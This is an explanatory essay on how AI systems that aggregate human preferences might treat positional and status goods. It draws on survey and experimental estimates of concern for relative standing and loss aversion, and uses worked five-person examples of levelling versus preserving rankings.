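# How AI systems that aggregate human preferences should treat positional and status goods

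## Why wishes for status are hard to add up

A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Examples include a place near the front of a queue and, where employers hire the best-qualified applicant, a university degree. Status, which is how highly a person is regarded relative to others, is perhaps the purest case, since nobody can have high status unless somebody else has lower status. People want positional goods, often badly, and this creates a problem for preference aggregators, which are systems that combine many people's preferences into one choice or policy. Elections are preference aggregators, and so are AI models that learn how to behave from the judgements of thousands of people. Such a system can at least try to get everybody enough to eat, but it cannot give everybody above-average status, however capable it becomes.

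### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth had disappointed people. Part of his answer was that growth delivers more of some goods and hardly any more of others. Industry can make more food and clothing every year, but not more Old Masters, coastline or posts at the top of a firm. Once people have met their basic needs, they compete for these scarce goods, and much of their effort is wasted. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," Hirsch wrote, in a line the philosopher Drissen quotes in *A Losing Game*.

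Education was his standard example. How much a degree helps a job applicant depends on how much schooling the person ahead in line has. If every applicant studies for another year, the line stays in the same order and each of them has spent a year. They may have learned something, since most positional goods have some value that does not depend on comparison. *Allocating Positional Goods*, by the economist Xiao (2026), includes a clearer example, priority boarding. A pass loses value with each additional passenger who buys one, and if all the passengers buy it, they have paid to board in the same random order as before.

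Writers since Hirsch have used "positional good" in different senses. The philosopher Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. The economist Robert Frank means goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift mean goods whose value to a holder depends on that holder's place in the distribution. A good can fit one of these definitions and not another. Access to the seashore is positional for Hirsch because the coast is limited, but a swimmer may not care who else swims. Headphones fit Frank's definition because a pair sounds worse once its owner has tried a better one, but the owner need not care about rank among headphone owners. Brighouse and Swift's definition is the useful one for adding up wishes, because it concerns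 what a good is worth to its holder, which is what an aggregator has to count.

### Three different wishes

Someone who says "I want to be ahead of the others" may want rank for its own sake, may want the things that rank brings, or may want the others to do badly. A system that records only what people say, or only what they do, will easily confuse these motives.

There is decent evidence that people want rank for itself. The review *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, and distinguishes it from power and financial success. Drawing on diverse research, it found that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on their status, and that people do a wide range of things to manage it. This dependence alone doesn't show that people want rank for itself, since status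 might make them healthier through what it brings them. But that explanation is harder to sustain when the definition already excludes money and power.

In other cases people want rank only because it gets them something else. Tyssedal gives the example of three attractive jobs that draw many more than three applicants and go to those who rank highest in qualifications. Each applicant has good reason to care about rank, but might stop caring if the employer opened more posts. The same is true of a passenger who buys priority boarding to avoid standing around. In these cases an aggregator can sometimes avoid the conflict, at least in principle, by supplying more of what people wanted rank for.

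Wanting others to do badly is different from wanting to rank above them. If a neighbour's roof starts to leak, someone who wants the best house on the street gains nothing if the neighbour's house was already worse, but someone who wants the neighbour to suffer still gains. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell groups sadism, pride and envy together as "negative-altruism preferences". The grouping is convenient but contestable. Someone who wants first place for its own sake can get it by rising or by a rival's falling, so they do have an interest in the rival ranking lower, but they need not take any pleasure in the rival's misery.

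Malicious wishes can do great damage in an aggregator even when few people have them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a case that Thomas Cederborg pointed out. People bargain over the future, and if the bargaining fails, a lottery makes one of them dictator. If 1% of them want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, then the lottery is worth roughly 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, which is slightly worse than nothing. The other 99% would therefore do better to hand over everything they have than to let the bargaining fail.

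### Adding up preferences

The leading principle for AI in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is that a machine's only objective should be "to maximize the realization of human preferences". The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. The principle is fairly clear when the machine serves one person, but serving several requires a rule for combining their preferences. Russell lists "relative preferences and positional goods" among the open problems in finding such a rule, along with the preferences of evil individuals and the difficulty of comparing one person's preferences with another's.

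The simplest rule is a sum. Economists write a person's utility as a number that is higher the better an outcome satisfies that person's preferences, and in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* Russell describes "a simple utilitarian AI" that picks whatever makes the total of everyone's utilities largest. A more general version gives each person a weight:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

Russell's slides cite a result by the economist John Harsanyi as the reason to take this form seriously. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. When people have the same expectations about the future, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of this kind for some choice of weights. The result does not determine what the weights should be.

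Most current language models aggregate preferences less explicitly. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that when the people comparing answers really disagree, fitting a single score becomes a way of settling their disagreement rather than just estimation. They show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the scores rank answers by their Borda scores, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule rewards broad acceptability over intense support. Because the data contain only people's choices,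 preferences that come from envy are indistinguishable from those that come from need.

A more ambitious proposal is to aggregate wishes that people do not yet have. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does not help him. For humanity as a whole, the AI would act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Coherence depends on how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. In Arbital's description of CEV, the AI leaves a matter alone where wishes fail to cohere. It would act on the nearly universal wish not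 to die, but let people choose their own pizza toppings because their tastes differ.

Wishes for status are hard to fit into this scheme. Everyone might agree with the sentence "I want to come first", but each person would mean something different by it, and any two of those wishes would conflict. Pizza toppings don't raise this problem, because one diner can have mushrooms while another has olives. Perhaps people who knew more would stop caring about first place. If they still cared, CEV would have no coherent way to act on their wishes.

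### Two friendly AIs

Phil Goetz described this difficulty starkly when writing about "friendly AI", an older name for AI that reliably serves human interests. He began with Hollywood memoirs in which very rich people seemed not to care how long their yachts were, as long as their own was the longest. From this he distinguished wishes for things with certain properties from wishes for a place in a ranking. Real people have both kinds, but one can imagine an AI built for each.

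It is hard for an AI to find out what things people want and produce them for everyone with limited resources, but satisfying one person's wish for a thing doesn't undo another's. An AI that serves wishes for superiority has to make each person count as better than the rest. Goetz calls this impossible, because the AI can hardly give status to one person without taking as much from others. Giving everybody a Rolls-Royce would satisfy people who wanted a car, but not people who wanted to outshine their neighbours. He speculates about workarounds, such as sending people on journeys near the speed of light so that their periods of high status last longer for them than their periods of low status, or giving them drugs that dull the pain of ranking low. He rules out having the AI talk people out of the wish, because he thinks an AI that corrects people's basic values is no longer friendly.

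Goetz shows that not everyone can have high rank. Whether all ways of distributing rank are equally good is a separate question, and numbers make the distinction easier to see.

### Five people and ten points

Suppose five people, A to E, are ranked with A at the top, and each person's status score is the number of people below them plus half the number tied with them. This is a small-scale version of the measure in Xiao's model. A scores 4, B 3, C 2, D 1 and E 0. If all five tie, each scores 2, because nobody is below them and they tie with four people.

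| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, E last | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A drops to last, the rest move up | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| A ties with B, D ties with E | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| All tie | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The total never moves, and the reason is simple. Five people make ten pairs, and each pair hands out exactly one point, either whole to the higher person or in halves to two who tie. Reordering changes who collects the point. It cannot create an eleventh. (Whether status in real life is fixed like this, when people live in many rankings at once, is disputed.)

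The half point for a tie is a choice, and the result depends on it. It makes sense in the boarding queue, where passengers in the same group board in random order, so on average half of one's own group boards later. But Xiao notes that Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, in work on badges for online contributors, count people at the same level as if they ranked above. By that rule, five people who all tie would have 0 each, so a tie would reduce total status instead of dividing it equally. With the half point, the total is the same whether people tie or are strictly ranked.

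Suppose that each person's utility is simply their status score, and that everyone has equal weight. The sum of utilities is 10 for every arrangement, so maximising it doesn't favour any of them. The Pareto test rules nothing out either, because with a fixed total nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Majority voting can go in a circle. In the table's second row, B, C, D and E each rise by one place while A falls by four, so four people out of five prefer it to the first row. Moving B to last place then raises the other four, so that change also wins by four votes to one. After five such votes everyone is back where they started. Borda scores avoid the circle, but if the options are all the possible strict orders plus the complete tie, each option scores one half. Drawing lots among the orders gives each person an expected status score of 2, the same as the tie.

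A point of status is seldom worth the same to everyone, although the discussion so far assumes that it is. For this reason, Drissen objects to the common description of status contests as zero-sum games. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to lead the same party. Ana has dreamed of it all her life, while Ben would quite like it. If Ana wins, she gains more satisfaction than Ben loses. Drissen therefore prefers to call such contests "win-lose", which means that one side can do better only if another does worse, without implying that the gains and losses cancel.

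Suppose five people are ranked, with 4 points of status for first place, then 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one of them, A, cares about each point twice as much as the others do. With A at the top, the utilities add up to 8 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 14. If all five are level, with 2 points each, the total is 12, and if A is at the bottom, it is 10. There are ten points of status in every case, but a system that maximises total utility would put A first because A cares about status most. The sum can therefore favour one ranking over another, but it does so because of how strongly people feel, which is hard to compare between people and easy to exaggerate.

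### Losses, gains and what a system can do

People may also feel a fall in rank more keenly than a rise. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and a person's reference point is the level from which they count gains and losses. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) builds a theory of consumer choice on these two ideas, drawing on experiments in which changing the reference point often reversed people's preferences. In the simplest form of loss aversion, a change of size *x* counts as *x* when it is a gain and as λ*x* when it is a loss, where λ is the loss weight. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pools 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, so λ = 2 is a reasonable round figure, though it is not an estimate for lost rank in particular.

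If B and C trade places, the scores still add up to 10. But if each compares their new place with their old one, C's rise counts as +1 and B's fall as −2, so the felt total drops by 1. The reference point matters as much as the weight given to losses. A score of 2 is a loss to someone who had 3 and a gain to someone who had 1, but it is neither when measured against the group's average of 2.

A designer building an aggregator for these five people can choose from three broad policies. Preserving keeps the existing order, so that A stays at 4 and E at 0 whatever else the system does for them. Levelling narrows or removes the differences. The system might bring all five to 2, or only tie A with B and D with E. Excluding gives no weight to wishes for relative standing. Russell proposes a version of this in his slides, where he says to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. The system would then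 compare outcomes by their effects on the five people's health, housing, free time and so on, regardless of the ranking that results.

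## Measuring how much people care about rank and about losing it

Whether a system should preserve a ranking, level it or exclude wishes about it depends partly on how much people care about rank and about losing it. If they hardly care where they stand, they lose little when the system excludes those wishes. If they care a great deal but mind falling no more than they enjoy rising, loss aversion gives no reason to keep the people now at the top where they are. A designer needs to estimate both the degree of positionality, which is the share of the value of extra consumption that comes from having more relative to others, and the loss weight, λ, which is how heavily people weigh losses relative to equal gains. Economists have a fairly standard method for estimating the first, though their results vary a lot. The loss weight is harder to estimate because most of the research on it concerns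 money rather than rank.

### Choosing between two societies

Many people would rather not admit to caring about rank, so economists offer them a choice between two imagined societies instead of asking outright. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway did this with American students in 1998. For holidays, the students chose between two weeks off when other people had four and one week off when other people had none. Only 20% chose the single week. For income, 48% preferred to have less money but more than others, according to *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001), which aimed to turn such choices into a measurement.

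The measurement needs a formula for how a person's own income, *x*, and the average income, *x̄*, combine. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman mainly use this one:

$$v = x^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{x}{\bar{x}}\right)^{\gamma} = \frac{x}{\bar{x}^{\,\gamma}}$$

Here *v* is how well off the person is and γ is the degree of positionality. When γ is 0, only the person's own income matters, and when γ is 1, only its ratio to the average matters.

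Suppose someone can have $2,500 a month in society A, where the average is $3,000, or $2,040 in society B, where the average is $2,000. Moving to B costs $460 a month but lifts the person from below the average to just above it. If the two seem equally good, then

$$\frac{2500}{3000^{\gamma}} = \frac{2040}{2000^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\ln(2500/2040)}{\ln(3000/2000)} = \frac{0.203}{0.405} \approx 0.5$$

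Someone who prefers A has a γ below 0.5, and someone who prefers B has a γ above 0.5. This threshold changes slightly with the formula, falling to 0.46 for the same two societies if one subtracts a share of the average income instead of dividing by a power of it.

If everyone's income doubles, a person with a γ of 0.5 gains only as much as if their income alone had risen by 41%, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41. The rest of the gain is lost because other people have become richer too. When one person's gain in relative standing harms those who fall behind, economists call that harm a positional externality, and it grows with γ.

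In the experiment, 325 students at the University of Costa Rica chose between societies for an imagined grandchild. Choosing for a grandchild was meant to keep them from thinking about their present circumstances, though the researchers expected them to answer from their own preferences. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. In society B, the average was always 240,000, while the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over seven questions. A student who accepted B at 285,000 but refused it at 270,000 would give up 15,000 colones to be above the average but not 30,000, which puts γ between 0.125 and 0.25.

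The average γ for income was 0.45, but only 18% of students had a γ between 0.25 and 0.75. Some 44% had a γ below 0.125, and 31% chose B every time, which implies a γ of 1 or more. The students who always chose B account for about 70% of the average. Some of them may have picked a simple rule to save effort, as Alpizar and colleagues suggest, or may have liked to see themselves as a certain kind of person. Either way, an aggregator that gave everybody a γ of 0.45 would overstate or understate most people's concern for rank.

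### Cars, holidays and safety

The same students answered similar questions about four goods that the grandchild's employer would provide. The grandchild could choose the make of car, for example, but not how much to spend on it.

| Good | Average γ | Average γ without students who always chose the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Cars | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 0.38 |
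| Holidays | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Housing and cars come out higher, as expected, since neighbours can see a house but not an insurance policy. The figures for insurance and holidays are still surprisingly high, perhaps partly because of the method. Students learn from the question exactly how well insured everybody else is, which hardly anyone knows in ordinary life. Alpizar and colleagues accept that these goods may be less positional in reality.

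Other surveys find a sharper contrast between goods. In *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) surveyed a random sample of people in Sweden and found income and cars highly positional, unlike leisure and car safety. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway in which health and safety were among the least positional matters. Bad things, such as unpleasant dental treatment, were also less positional than good ones, such as restaurant meals. These findings suggest that a preference aggregator can improve everybody's health and safety without most of the benefit cancelling out.

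A recent American estimate for income is much lower. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 4,934 adults and added what other people think the person earns as a third feature of each option. In their preferred experiment, participants would on average give up 0.164% of their own income to make the average income 1% lower. That percentage is γ in the formula above, so the estimate is 0.16, compared with 0.45 in Costa Rica. The comparison is rough because the American estimate holds constant what other people think the person earns.

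This average also combines opposite preferences. About 59% of participants wanted the people around them to be poorer, but 41% wanted them to be richer, perhaps because richer neighbours pay for better public services. For school grades, by contrast, people on average preferred to live among others with good grades. A low γ can therefore mean that people care little about rank, or that they care about it and also value prosperous or educated neighbours.

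Bottan and colleagues found that participants would give up 0.259% of their income for others to think them 1% richer. The satisfaction of being richer without anyone knowing was at most 19.3% as important as being seen to be richer. In the experiment, participants predicted the most common answer and earned a bonus if they were right. The idea is that people guess from their own preferences but feel less need to look modest. When the researchers asked people directly what they preferred, participants on average said they wanted others to think them *poorer*. If the researchers are right that modesty explains the difference, a system that took the direct answers at face value would wrongly conclude that people want to seem poorer.

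*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects this kind of evidence, arguing that people's behavior shows they want more real income, whatever they choose in a survey. But not all behavior supports this. Bottan and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes, and a study in which people paid for premium credit cards that showed their acquaintances how exclusive they were. The objection is still useful against the higher survey figures, since respondents choosing between imaginary societies don't have to live on the lower income.

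### Being respected more than others

Income and cars are only stand-ins for status. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) studied respect directly and asked whether people want a lot of it or want more of it than others have. A person can be highly respected without being more respected than others, because the members of a group can all think highly of one another.

Their laboratory experiment involved 226 students in groups of five. Each student rated the others from short profiles that the researchers had made up, and then received a rating out of 7 that was also made up. The student's own rating was either 4 or 6, and the average rating of the others was also either 4 or 6. The students then reported their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, which the researchers combined into one measure of well-being.

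Students felt better when their own rating was high and worse when other people's ratings were high. Students who had the only 6 in their group felt better than students in groups where everyone had a 6, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the students cared only about relative status.

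Students who wanted to lead, but had no interest in rank for its own sake, could also have produced this pattern. The researchers had told them that the ratings would determine who led the group in a later exercise. Someone rated 6 among 4s would probably lead, but a tie at 6 gave nobody a better chance than a tie at 4.

The survey of 715 Americans avoids this problem. Participants chose between a group where their status was 5 and the average was 6, and a group where the average was 4 and their own status was somewhere from 5 down to 3.33. Each person saw only one of seven versions, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. When their status would stay at 5, 75% chose the second group. When it would drop to 4.08, 53% did, and at 3.33, 27% did. Assigning a γ of 0 to the 25% who rejected the second group even at 5, a γ of 1 to the 27% who chose it at 3.33, and the midpoint of their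 interval to everyone else gives an average of 0.52. When participants were asked which group would make them happier, the average was 0.56.

These figures imply that about half the value of extra respect is available to everyone at once, while the laboratory result implies that none of it is. Anderson and Hildreth suspect that people in the survey understated how competitive they were, which is plausible given what Bottan and colleagues found about direct questions.

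### First place and last place

The status score used for five people gives every step in a ranking equal value. Shechter and Hardisty (2020), in *Preferences for rank in competition*, tested whether people value rank this way. They studied more than 3,000 people, most of whom imagined a six-person contest to walk the most steps or solve the most puzzles. The contests had no prizes and the contestants were anonymous.

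In this method, a participant chooses between finishing third for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of first place and a 50% chance of last. The researchers then adjust the odds until the participant finds the two options about equally good. If first place is worth 1 and last place is worth 0, someone who is indifferent at a 60% chance of coming first values third place at 0.6.

In both of the six-person studies, second place was worth 0.35 more than fifth on average, and the drop from first to second was 0.21 or 0.22 larger than the rise from last to fifth. These figures put second place at about 0.57 and fifth at about 0.22. Moving from second to first is therefore worth 0.43 and moving from last to fifth is worth 0.22, while the three steps in between average 0.12. Equal steps would each be worth 0.2.

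The results might differ outside imaginary contests. Shechter and Hardisty describe an experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues (2014), who gave each member of a group of six a random amount of money and showed everyone the ranking. People in last place were especially willing to gamble to escape it, but people near the top showed no special interest in reaching first. Perhaps winning means more when people have competed for it. Shechter and Hardisty also acknowledge that if everyone could see the results, the shame of coming last might outweigh the glory of coming first.

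A designer should be careful about combining these steps with a loss weight. Shechter and Hardisty attribute the large top step to loss aversion, because someone in second place may compare their position with first place and feel the shortfall as a loss. Multiplying 0.43 by λ could then count the same feeling twice. Their participants also did not consider ties, so the figures don't show how much six people would value sharing one rank.

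### How much more do losses count?

The traditional estimate is that people weigh losses a little over twice as heavily as equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, which *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses as its benchmark. The paper also cites a range of 1.8 to 2.7 from Novemsky and Kahneman, depending on what people stand to lose.

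Recent work has lowered the figure and made it less certain. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, compares three meta-analyses. Brown and colleagues' mean of about 1.96 is the highest. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data for lotteries in which the possible gains and losses were of equal size and came in no particular order, and found a λ of 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion.

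One possible reason is that many experiments offer larger gains than losses. Losing £10 may then seem like a big loss and winning £10 a small win, even if people don't generally weigh losses more heavily. Whatever the reason, λ evidently depends on how researchers present the choice. This matters for rankings because when two neighbours swap places, one rises as much as the other falls. The parallel with Yechiam and Zeif's lotteries is imperfect, since there the same person faces both the gain and the loss, but it is a reason not to assume that λ is 2 for rank.

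### Falling in rank

Yong, Pettit and Spataro (2010), in *Holding your place*, ran three experiments on loss aversion for status. In the first, people valued their status more highly after recalling a risk of losing it than after recalling a chance to gain it, and they would pay more to avoid a loss of status than to achieve a gain. In the second, people worked harder to prevent a loss than to achieve a gain. In the third, people at risk of losing status put more resources into protecting it, even though this hurt their group and meant giving up money they might have earned.

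These experiments suggest that λ is above 1 for status, at least when people anticipate a change. The third also shows that people who feel threatened may harm others to defend their position, and no loss weight captures that harm. A system that keeps putting ranks at risk could cause much of this behaviour even if few people fell.

Dolan and Lordan (2019), in *Climbing up Ladders and Sliding down Snakes*, examined how people feel after moving up or down the income distribution. They used a British study that has followed people born in one week of April 1970, and compared each person's household income fifth at age 30 or 34 with their parents' fifth when the person was 10. They held the person's current and childhood incomes constant, along with many other characteristics, to isolate the effect of moving.

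At age 30, people who had moved up at least one fifth rated their life satisfaction 0.161 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who had moved down rated it 0.319 points lower. The drop is modest, about a sixth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ). Dolan and Lordan also used several questionnaires on mental health. Dividing the harm of moving down by the benefit of moving up gives a rough loss weight for each measure.

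| Measure | Age | Benefit of moving up | Harm of moving down | Harm ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 30 | 0.161 | 0.319 | 2.0 |
| Life satisfaction | 34 | 0.127 | 0.167 | 1.3 |
| Psychological distress | 30 | 0.217 | 0.256 | 1.2 |
| Psychological distress, short version | 34 | 0.116 | 0.095 | 0.8 |
| General mental health | 30 | 0.311 | 0.300 | 1.0 |
| Low mood and restlessness | 34 | 0.167 | 0.195 | 1.2 |

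Dolan and Lordan interpret these results as loss aversion, and for life satisfaction at age 30 the ratio is close to the textbook value of 2. The mental health ratios are nearer to 1. Results using income percentiles instead of fifths support their interpretation better. The ratios are then about 1.7 for life satisfaction at 30, 1.5 at 34, and 2 for general mental health at 30. The effects are so small and uncertain that the ratios are reasonably consistent with anything from 1 to 2.

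The ratio λ is uninformative when income differences are measured in absolute amounts of money. Each £100 a week by which a 30-year-old's household income fell below their parents' was associated with a drop of 0.832 in life satisfaction, while each £100 above was associated with a rise of only 0.005. This gives a λ of more than 160, but only because the rise was close to zero.

It is also unclear how much of this harm reflects status. When Dolan and Lordan accounted for how well people thought they were managing financially, the harm of moving down a fifth shrank from 0.319 to 0.193, which suggests that money worries were part of the problem. They found no significant effect on well-being from moving up or down between occupational classes, which is arguably a closer measure of how others regard a person. They warn that the results do not prove that mobility caused the differences, since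 people who rise or fall may differ in other ways. Most people who earn less than their parents did also have not lost a position they once held themselves.

### Before the fall and after it

The amount someone would pay to keep a position may be quite different from how bad they would feel without it. The amount depends on how much money they have and on whatever comes with the position, such as a salary. It also depends on their forecast of how they would feel, which they make while thinking about the loss. Yong, Pettit and Spataro's participants valued the same status more when they had just been thinking about losing it. After a loss, people have time to get used to it.

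*The value of social position* (Rigoli, 2024) gives some idea of how that might work. Rigoli asked 50 people to imagine being a professional cyclist who had just finished fifth out of 50. Participants rated their happiness at 8.52 out of 10 if the cyclist's earlier finishes had averaged around tenth, and at 9.52 if they had averaged around twentieth. People seem to judge a position against the ones they are used to. If so, someone who falls will mind it less as they spend longer at the lower rank, and someone who rises will gradually stop enjoying it. But the participants judged imaginary careers at a single moment, so Rigoli did not observe anyone adapting.

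How quickly people adapt to a change in rank matters, as well as whether they adapt. Suppose C overtakes B in a ranking and λ is 2, so that in the first year B's loss counts as 2 and C's gain as 1. If both feelings halve every year, B loses 4 in total and C gains 2, so the loss still counts double. If C's pleasure halves every year but B keeps three-quarters of the pain from each year to the next, B loses 8 in total and the loss counts four times as much as the gain. If instead B's pain halves every year and C keeps three-quarters of the pleasure, B loses 4 and C gains 4, so over the whole period the loss counts no more than the gain.

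There is some evidence that the effects of losses last longer than those of gains. Dolan and Lordan cite a 2005 study by Burchardt, which found that people adapt faster to rises in income than to falls. Their own figures seem to point the other way. Between ages 30 and 34, the harm of having moved down a fifth shrank by nearly half, while the benefit of having moved up shrank by only about 20%. However, the comparison does not follow the same losses over four years, because they measured incomes again at 34. Some people who had fallen by then had not fallen at 30, and some who had fallen at 30 had since recovered. A designer who learns λ from what people will pay should therefore ask them again some time after their rank has changed.

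### Ranges to start from

The ranges below are judgements about where to begin, not confidence intervals.

| Estimate | Range to try | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| γ for income | 0.15 to 0.5 | Bottan and colleagues; Alpizar and colleagues |
| γ for cars and housing | 0.45 to 0.65 | Alpizar and colleagues |
| γ for holidays and insurance | 0 to 0.4 | Carlsson and colleagues; Alpizar and colleagues |
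| γ for health and safety | 0 to 0.2 | Carlsson and colleagues; Solnick and Hemenway |
| γ for respect | 0.5 to 1 | Anderson and Hildreth |
| λ for rank | 1 to 2 | Dolan and Lordan; the three meta-analyses |

For rank in the strict sense, such as first place in a list, γ is 1 by definition, so a designer doesn't need a survey to measure it. The designer still has to find out how much people care about the list.

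The range for λ is wide enough to change a decision, since a swap between neighbours in the five-person ranking produces a net loss of one point at λ = 2 but none at λ = 1. A value of 2 is at the top of the plausible range for rank, so a designer who uses it alone gives the existing order more protection than the evidence clearly supports. It would be better to compare policies at both ends of the range. If the best policy differs between them, the available evidence is not enough to determine which policy is best.

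Nearly all estimates of γ come from hypothetical choices. People may misjudge what they would want, or hide it, and these errors may not cancel out. In Bottan and colleagues' experiments, the average answer about being seen as rich reversed when participants earned a bonus for predicting the most common choice instead of stating their own preference.

The samples are also narrow, and include Costa Rican students, Americans who answer online surveys for pay, and British people who are all the same age. Even within the Costa Rican sample, women cared more about relative income than men did, and law students more than engineers. Results from poorer countries are mixed. Some studies find that people there are better off when those around them earn more, perhaps because neighbours share what they have. For such a community γ could be negative, and an aggregator that used 0.45 would count a neighbour's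 higher income as a harm when it was a benefit.

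## Choosing the point from which gains and losses are counted

After choosing a loss weight, a designer still has to choose the reference point that determines which changes count as losses. People probably use more than one. Even with the same scores and loss weight, an aggregator that compares people with their own past will tend to preserve a ranking, while one that compares them with the group average will tend to make positions more equal.

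### The same five people, counted two ways

Suppose A to E start with scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the system brings all of them to 2. With λ = 2, each point of loss counts as −2 and each point of gain as +1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change, counted from own past score | −4 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| Old ranking, counted from the average | +2 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
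| Level ranking, counted from the average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If gains and losses are counted from the past, A and B lose three points between them, and D and E gain three. Losses count double, so the net result is 3 − 6 = −3, and levelling looks like a mistake. If they are counted from the average, the old ranking scores −3 each year it lasts, because D and E feel their three points below the average twice as strongly as A and B feel their three points above it. The level ranking scores 0, so levelling gains 3 a year.

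The general formulas are short. Total status is fixed, so the points that some people gain always equal the points that others lose. If *M* is the total upward movement, meaning the sum of everybody's rises, the felt value of a change counted from the past is

$$M - \lambda M = -(\lambda - 1)M$$

Similarly, the points that people hold above the average equal the points by which others fall short of it. If *H* is the total held above the average, the felt value of a ranking in any one year is

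$$H - \lambda H = -(\lambda - 1)H$$

Complete levelling requires A and B to give up exactly the points they held above the average, so *M* equals *H*. The two methods then give results of the same size and opposite sign, whatever λ is. With λ = 1.3, levelling produces a loss of 0.9 when counted from the past and a gain of 0.9 a year when counted from the average. A better estimate of λ would make the size of the loss or gain more certain, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the methods.

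If the system only ties A with B and D with E, then B and E each rise by half a point, so the change scores −1 when counted from the past. Counted from the average, the change makes no difference, because A and B together are still three points above the average. On this measure, levelling helps only when points pass from people above the average to people below it. The score also doesn't depend on who holds which place. If the order is reversed, so that E comes first and A last, the ranking still scores −3. Counted from the past, the reversal scores −6, because D rises by two points and E by four.

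### Why counting from the past protects any ranking

In a move from the level ranking to the hierarchy, A and B gain three points and D and E lose three, so the net result counted from the past is again −3. A system that uses this method will therefore reject both leveling a hierarchy and creating one. If λ is above 1 and only status is at stake, it will reject every change of ranking.

Levelling the hierarchy produces a felt total of −3 and restoring it produces another −3, so everyone ends up back in their old place with a felt total of −6. The −3 must therefore measure the net loss people feel in moving between the two rankings, not how much worse one ranking is than the other.

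People's stated preferences can show the same pattern. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which the researchers labelled the status quo. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, unreliable service that the other group had. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service. An aggregator that took these answers at face value would conclude that each group happened to have the service that suited it best.

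Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for the existing state *status quo bias*, and they count loss aversion among its sources. Their reversal test is a way to detect it. When people think that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse, the test is to ask them about a change in the opposite direction. If they think that would be worse too, they need to explain why no small change either way would improve on the present level. A quantity that can take many values usually has few such levels, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. If people can't explain this, there is reason to suspect bias.

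Bostrom and Ord developed the test for the debate about enhancing human intelligence, but they also apply it to redistribution. Someone who opposes both more and less redistribution should be able to say why the current amount is right. The same goes for the distribution of status. Suppose A and B share the top of a ranking with 3.5 points each, C has 2, and D and E have 0.5 each. If gains and losses are counted from people's past positions, giving everyone the same score produces a net loss of 3, and splitting the ties so that A to E stand in strict order again produces a net loss of 1. The method rejects both changes, but it would also reject changes from any other starting point, so it doesn't explain what is special about this one.

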